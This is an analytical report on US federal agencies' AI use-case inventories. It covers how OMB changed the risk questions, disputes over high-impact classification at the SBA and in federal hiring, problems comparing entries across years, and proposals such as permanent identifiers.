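Vought argued that fewer requirements reduce redundancy and unnecessary burden, and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk. He wanted "the minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy use, written so that agencies could understand them and carry them out. Stosz made a related point under the previous administration, warning against asking too much. Long forms can produce careless answers, and an agency may reasonably object to questions about safeguards it no longer has to provide.

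These arguments are stronger for the inventory as a whole than for the risk questions. Agencies never had to answer the risk questions for ordinary uses, so removing them saves work only on the systems with the greatest potential for harm. The answers were also useful whether or not the safeguards were required. Someone whose benefits depend on an AI system would want to know if they can ask for a human instead, but the 2025 inventory has no field where an agency can report that it offers this choice.

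The question about disparities was the most political of the six. FedScoop suggested that its removal reflected the administration's rejection of diversity, equity and inclusion policies. If so, the government removed the question because it no longer wanted the information, rather than to shorten the form.

CDT's 2023 proposals would have added little work for agencies, which already had to prepare the documents. Yet OMB did not ask agencies in either year to link to their impact assessments or to report waivers in the inventory entry. A "yes" to the question about an impact assessment shows that the document exists, but outsiders cannot judge its quality.

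### The fraud-detection pilot at the Small Business Administration

The agency's classification decides whether any of these questions apply, and a dispute at the Small Business Administration (SBA) shows how differently the same definition can be read. In January 2026, the SBA signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). In July, the agency announced a new phase, using the software to find fraud in pandemic relief loans (SBA, 2026). It expected the technology to produce leads, support criminal enforcement and help recover money.

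The SBA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, published a review in September. Bracken reported that the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

The text of M-25-21 mostly supports the inspector general. The presumed categories include detecting the fraudulent use of government services, in an item that also covers federal loans. The managers could argue that the AI is not a principal basis for a penalty, because a flag is only a lead and investigators gather their own evidence before anyone is penalized. But opening an investigation is also an action, and it may significantly affect a borrower even if the agency finds nothing. If the flag is the main reason for the investigation, the definition arguably applies at that point. In any case, the managers' view would require a written justification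 to the Chief AI Officer, because the use appears to fall in a presumed category.

Readers of the inventory could not have learned of the dispute, because the SBA had not listed the pilot. That may be partly because the contract dates from January, after the December deadline for submissions to OMB, and agencies don't have to add new uses between yearly inventories. But the SBA did not post its first inventory until March and could have included the pilot then. GAO also found that the SBA had not consistently reported its uses of AI, and the inspector general found that it had no process for identifying high-impact uses.

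A high-impact classification would trigger the nine risk questions only once the system was fully deployed, not while the project was still a pilot. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses, but this does not mean it accepted the classification of the pilot.

### AI in federal hiring

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, had the opposite concern, writing in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies were "overly cautious" in interpreting the high-impact standard while hiring someone took an average of 87 days. OPM's director, Scott Kupor (2026), therefore sent agencies a memo in August, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, with OPM's own reading of M-25-21. OPM consulted OMB on the memo, but OPM's views do not bind agencies, which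 remain responsible for their own determinations.

Kupor concluded that four kinds of AI use are generally not high-impact:

- drafting job announcements and related material;
- supporting the evaluation of applicants, including résumé screening;
- checking files for completeness before a final job offer;
- analyzing completed hiring in aggregate.

Kupor argues that if an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches a decision, the "principal basis" for that decision is the official's reasoning rather than the AI's output. He stresses that human approval alone is not enough, and that the use is high-impact if officials merely ratify what the AI produces. For résumé screening, the AI should point to the documents behind its summary, and the official should examine the whole application and be able to reach the same result from the original documents.

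Kupor applied this reasoning even to AI that scores and ranks candidates. In his view, such a system is typically not high-impact if an official can trace each score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers, and reviews and certifies the result. If nobody can trace the scores, the use should count as high-impact even if an official signs off.

In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), CDT policy analyst Quinn Anex-Ries said the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he objected to its treatment of applicant evaluations, arguing that a tool's summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job even though the tool isn't subject to the minimum practices. He had seen the same reasoning in the 2025 inventories, where agencies often concluded that AI was not high-impact if it did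 not make the decision directly.

Kupor's conditions answer part of this objection, but they are hard to verify. An official who reads every application in full saves little time with the AI's summaries, so the promised speed creates pressure to rely on them. Kupor recommends sampling and quality checks, and his model text for agencies commits them to revisit a determination if audits show that human review is not working. But the agency would have to discover the problem itself. Once it decides a tool is not high-impact, it does not have to report in the inventory whether it trains the reviewers or monitors the results.

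The memo still requires officials to document each determination for the Chief AI Officer, and other hiring laws, such as those on veterans' preference and disability access, continue to apply. Under the 2024 rules, a résumé-screening tool that significantly influenced hiring would have needed a risk assessment and a personal decision by the Chief AI Officer to be exempt from the same safeguards.

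## Can one year's answers be compared with another's?

Readers can compare some answers across years, but not most. The totals depend on the date of the count and on which kinds of AI the rules covered that year. To compare what an agency reported about one system, a reader has to find the system's entry in both years' files and check that the agency had to answer the question both times.

### The totals

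OMB's consolidated files have 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. The 2024 file was smaller when OMB first released it, because several agencies missed the deadline. Gizmodo counted 1,757 entries before the departments of Justice, Education and Transportation had published their lists, and FedScoop later reported 2,133.

The growth rate for 2025 depends on which of these counts is the base:

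- From 1,757 to 3,611 is an increase of 1,854 entries, or about 106%.
- From 2,133 to 3,611 is an increase of 1,478 entries, or about 69%.

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) used the early 2024 count and reported a 105% increase. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) used the later count and reported 69%. The lower rate is more accurate because the later count includes agencies that reported late. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) mixed the two counts, giving the later one, 2,133, as the 2024 total but describing the 2025 total as more than double, which is true only against the early count.

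The choice of count also affects whether growth seems to be speeding up. With the early count, agencies added 1,047 entries in 2024 and 1,854 in 2025. With the later count, they added nearly the same number each year, 1,423 and then 1,478.

Changes in what agencies counted also affected the totals. NASA listed 33 uses in 2023 and 18 in 2024, according to GAO, and then 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency's actual use had not changed much, but that it had started to include research and development projects, partly because of the new reporting requirements. The Energy Department's total went from 178 in 2023 to 79 in 2024 and 340 in 2025. The department had attributed its 2023 rise to a clarification of what counted as research. The government's total grew by about 51% in 2025 without NASA, and by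 about 40% without NASA and Energy.

Even that lower rate is an imprecise measure of new AI use. About 9% of the 2025 entries are for retired uses, and many others are for systems that agencies have not deployed yet. Moving common commercial products to a separate list probably reduced the total. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that better reporting, new uses and NASA probably all contributed to the increase.

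The 2024 lists that came in late also affect comparisons of risk. In Gizmodo's early count, 227 of 1,757 uses, or 13%, were likely to affect rights or safety. Brookings counted 351, or 16.5%, in the fuller file. The 2025 file has 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3%. The number of uses in the top risk category therefore rose from either 2024 count, but their share barely changed from the early count and fell by a quarter from the later one. NASA accounts for part of the fall because it added hundreds of entries and had only one high-impact use.

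### Matching entries without lasting identifiers

A permanent number for each use case would make it easy to follow a system from year to year, but agencies may leave these numbers out of their public lists. The 2024 consolidated file has no column for them, and 704 entries in the 2025 file have no number.

Das and colleagues therefore had to work out which entries described the same system. They compared entries only within the same agency and started with titles that were identical or nearly so. This produced 1,162 pairs between 2024 and 2025, none of them through an identifier. For the remaining entries, they calculated a similarity score for every possible pair:

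*S* = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau

Each of the three parts runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much wording the two entries share. An algorithm then proposed the best set of one-to-one pairs within each agency. The study's first author reviewed each proposed pair that scored at least 0.48 overall and also met a minimum score for the title, or for the title and description together.

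The review was necessary because good and bad matches could have similar scores. Das accepted a pair that scored 0.51, in which both titles included "Taxpayer 90" and only one added "Palantir prototype". He rejected a pairing of "Climate Change Assessment Tool" with "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48. He accepted 170 of the 186 proposed pairs for 2024 and 2025, bringing the total to 1,332.

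These pairs cover 62% of the 2024 entries and 37% of the 2025 entries. The other 2,279 entries in the 2025 file are not necessarily new uses, because an agency may have renamed, merged or split a use or moved it to another bureau. The researchers found far fewer matches between 2023 and 2024, only 254, and could follow only 150 uses through all three years.

The researchers acknowledge that they set the scoring rules and thresholds themselves and that no benchmark exists to test them against. They also acknowledge that uses whose names stayed the same were easier to match, so the results may not hold for uses that agencies renamed or substantially changed.

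Lurie, Fauser and colleagues (2026) had encountered the same problem in *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes*. They compared the inventory with two other public records: system-of-records notices, in which agencies announce that they keep files on individuals, and information collection requests, which agencies submit to OMB before collecting information from the public. They also matched 2024 entries with 2025 entries. According to Das and colleagues, the paper found that systems were hard to track because they had no lasting identifiers, entries varied in how much they covered, and the inventory came out only once a year. Missing identifiers therefore make it harder both to compare years and to check an entry against other government records.

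### Comparing only the answers that agencies owed

A blank cell may mean that an agency skipped a question or that it did not have to answer. Das and colleagues used OMB's instructions and data dictionaries to determine which questions agencies had to answer for each entry. They then compared answers only where they were required in both years. They could not do this for 2023 because that year's file had no data dictionary.

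Brookings reported that most 2025 entries have no details on development, while Das and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of the required answers were blank. Both are right, because agencies had to report who developed a system only for pilots and deployed uses.

In 2024, about a fifth of the required answers to this question were blank. As agencies filled these gaps, the share of every type of answer rose: in-house development from 31.8% to 34.1%, contractors from 35.3% to 37.3%, and a combination from 11.7% to 26.1%. Excluding blanks, however, purely in-house development fell from about 40% to 35% of answers. OMB had also reworded the options, so this drop may not reflect a real change in how agencies obtain AI.

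For matched uses that had to answer in both years, the results for eight questions were as follows:

| Question | Uses that had to answer in both years | Gained an answer | Lost an answer | Answered in both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who developed the system | 548 | 116 | 5 | 425 |
| Description of the data | 548 | 140 | 46 | 294 |
| Authorization to operate | 548 | 110 | 89 | 349 |
| Personal information | 485 | 102 | 90 | 289 |
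| Custom code | 485 | 110 | 3 | 372 |
| Impact assessment | 26 | 0 | 9 | 17 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 26 | 1 | 9 | 16 |
| Appeals | 26 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

The remaining uses had no answer in either year or had an answer, such as "unknown", that the researchers could not count as a gain or loss.

Agencies had to answer the question about an impact assessment in both years for only 26 matched uses, mainly because the requirement depended on a use's stage and risk category. Nine of these uses had an answer only in the earlier year, and none had one only in the later year. That is a poor result for those systems, but 26 uses are too few to show whether agencies in general became better or worse at assessing risk.

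Most of the gains and losses in answers to the general questions came from two departments. Across four of these questions, the Justice Department accounted for 89% of the new answers and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for 84% of the lost ones. Justice left the question about personal information blank in every 2024 entry that required an answer, then answered it every time in 2025. VA did nearly the opposite, leaving the question blank for all 159 uses that required an answer in 2025. Government-wide response rates for these questions therefore mostly reflect how these two departments filled in the form.

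Answers can also change because an agency reads the question differently. The Interior Department's answers on security authorization went from mostly "yes" to mostly "no", and 52 of its matched uses switched from "yes" to "no". These systems may have lost their authorization, or the department may have stopped counting the approval of a larger system that contains the AI.

Higher response rates did not always bring more information. Agencies named a technique in 44.4% of entries in 2023 and 99.3% in 2025, but the 2025 answers are broad categories such as "classical machine learning" or "computer vision". The share of required answers about demographic variables that were left blank fell from 57.6% to 34.5%, but the number of entries that named any variables also fell, from 65 to 36. The researchers counted any substantive text as an answer, including general assurances that a system followed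 the law.

The share of agencies that reported using common commercial AI to summarize long reports rose from 39.0% to 86.7%. Some of this is probably real growth, but the switch to agency-wide answers also made such uses easier to report.

### Changes in risk category

Das and colleagues found that 228 of the 272 matched uses that were rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024 became high-impact in 2025. Another 16 became "presumed high-impact but not high-impact", and the other 28 became not high-impact. About one in six therefore left the top category and no longer had to answer the risk questions. Brookings matched uses by agency and name alone and similarly found that 85% stayed in the top category, while 32 uses left it.

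Agencies gave no reason for reclassifying 18 of the 28 uses that became not high-impact, and OMB did not require one. Some of these changes may be correct, because the 2025 definition is narrower in places. But without a reason, readers cannot tell whether the agency applied the new definition, changed the system or corrected an earlier mistake.

The new "presumed" category also made some decisions more visible. It includes 44 matched uses that agencies had marked as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting in 2024.

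The written justifications were often unhelpful. Agencies gave one for 109 of the 110 uses in the "presumed" category, but the researchers found only 69 different texts. In several entries, the Energy Department postponed the decision instead of explaining it, writing that the system was still in development and that its impact was undetermined.

Similar systems also ended up in different categories. PATTERN, which estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, had two entries in both 2024 and 2025. Both entries were rights-impacting in 2024. In 2025, the Office of Justice Programs classified its entry as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. A count of high-impact uses therefore depends partly on which office fills in the form.

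### Two entries across the years

Most of the public description of VA's Care Assessment Needs Score disappeared between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, VA reported that the data included patients' medical conditions, laboratory results, medications and social history, and that the model used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as inputs. VA also answered that the use did not involve personally identifiable information, which a reader might have questioned given the other answers. In 2025, VA left all three fields blank, though nothing in the entry indicates that the system had changed.

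The Justice Department moved LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial service for searching records about people, from rights-impacting in 2024 to "presumed high-impact but not high-impact", although it described the system's outputs identically in both years. It justified the new category with a sentence that restates OMB's definition of high-impact and denies that the system meets it, and it used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in that category. The department had left the question about an impact assessment blank for Accurint in 2024, and under the new category it no longer had to answer.

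### Why an answer can disappear

Das and colleagues identify four reasons why an answer about risk or oversight may be missing from a later inventory:

- *OMB removed the question.* The 2025 file has no column on whether the AI can act without human involvement, for example. Readers can discover this by comparing the two files' columns.
- *The agency reclassified the use.* This happened with Accurint. The new category is visible, but readers have to find the old entry to know that it changed.
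- *The agency left the answer blank.* This happened with VA's score. Readers need the data dictionary to know that the agency owed an answer.
- *The system changed.* An agency may have altered what the system does, so that the old answer no longer applies. The inventory has no field for explaining this.

Only a change in the system means that the government is using AI differently. The researchers argue that the latest inventory looks the same in all four cases, which is true for someone who reads only the latest entry. A careful reader with both years' files and the data dictionaries can often identify a removed question or a new category, but usually cannot tell whether the system changed.

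### Corrections after publication

Agencies' 2025 answers kept changing after publication because OMB required updates as agencies met the April 3, 2026 deadline for protecting people from the risks of high-impact AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how agencies responded. VA filled in all nine risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or into retirement. Das and colleagues found no answer on potential impacts in the same number of deployed high-impact VA entries, 94, so the April 2026 consolidated file they used probably contained VA's answers from before the update.

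Other agencies changed the category instead. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system as not high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same with two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had not posted updates when FedScoop checked.

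Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. It generally filled in the missing risk answers, but some entries lost information, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026):

- Customs and Border Protection moved a mobile identity tool for travelers out of the high-impact category. It gave no reason and erased the risk answers it had already provided.
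- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed a license plate reader from deployed back to pilot and removed its risk answers, all of which had been "in-progress".
- The Transportation Security Administration deleted the entry for AskTSA, an assistant for staff who answer the public's questions, which it had deployed in December 2024.

The update also corrected the status of a translation tool for immigration interviews. The January version had listed it as pre-deployment, but ICE reported in the update that it had been in operation since June 2025. Anyone who counted deployed systems from the January version would have missed it.

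The department also retired four uses, including ICE's Hurricane Score, which rated how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond. ICE had already changed the score's entry between 2024 and 2025. It removed bias from the listed risks, leaving only false positives, and removed country of origin from the listed demographic inputs. It had also reported an established appeals process, but later said that the law precludes one. Das and colleagues found no explanation for any of these changes.

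Because of these updates, there is no single set of 2025 answers, and a comparison with 2026 could give different results depending on whether it uses an agency's January list, OMB's April file or a later correction. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT told FedScoop that other agencies could learn from Homeland Security's attempt, since the public should not have to wait a year for important changes. Frequent updates help show what an agency is doing now, but they make comparisons harder unless the agency keeps the earlier versions.

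### Proposed remedies

Das and colleagues call the problem "palimpsestic accountability", after the palimpsest, a manuscript page that someone has scraped clean and written over. They propose four changes:

- Every use should have a permanent public identifier, and each inventory should come with a log of changes to the questions, answer options and rules. Old answers and retired entries should stay visible.
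- Whenever a use enters or leaves a risk category, the agency should name the old and new categories, the office responsible and the evidence. It should also state whether the system, the criteria or only the record changed.
- The public files should distinguish a blank answer from a pending update, a requirement that has ended, an answer withheld by law and a question that does not apply.
- Agencies should describe how human oversight works, including when reviewers see the AI's output, what training and time they have, and whether they can reject it.

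Permanent identifiers would be the easiest to introduce. Agencies already have to give OMB an identifier for each use, so OMB could stop letting them remove it from the public file. Codes for missing answers would also add little work, because the rules already determine which questions agencies must answer for each entry.

Explaining every change of category would take more work, but only for a limited number of uses. Among the matched uses in 2025, 44 left the top category and 13 entered it from "neither". The human oversight proposal would fit least well with OMB's current policy, because it would lengthen a questionnaire that OMB has just shortened.

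OMB had not publicly responded to the proposals, as far as is known, by December 5, 2026.
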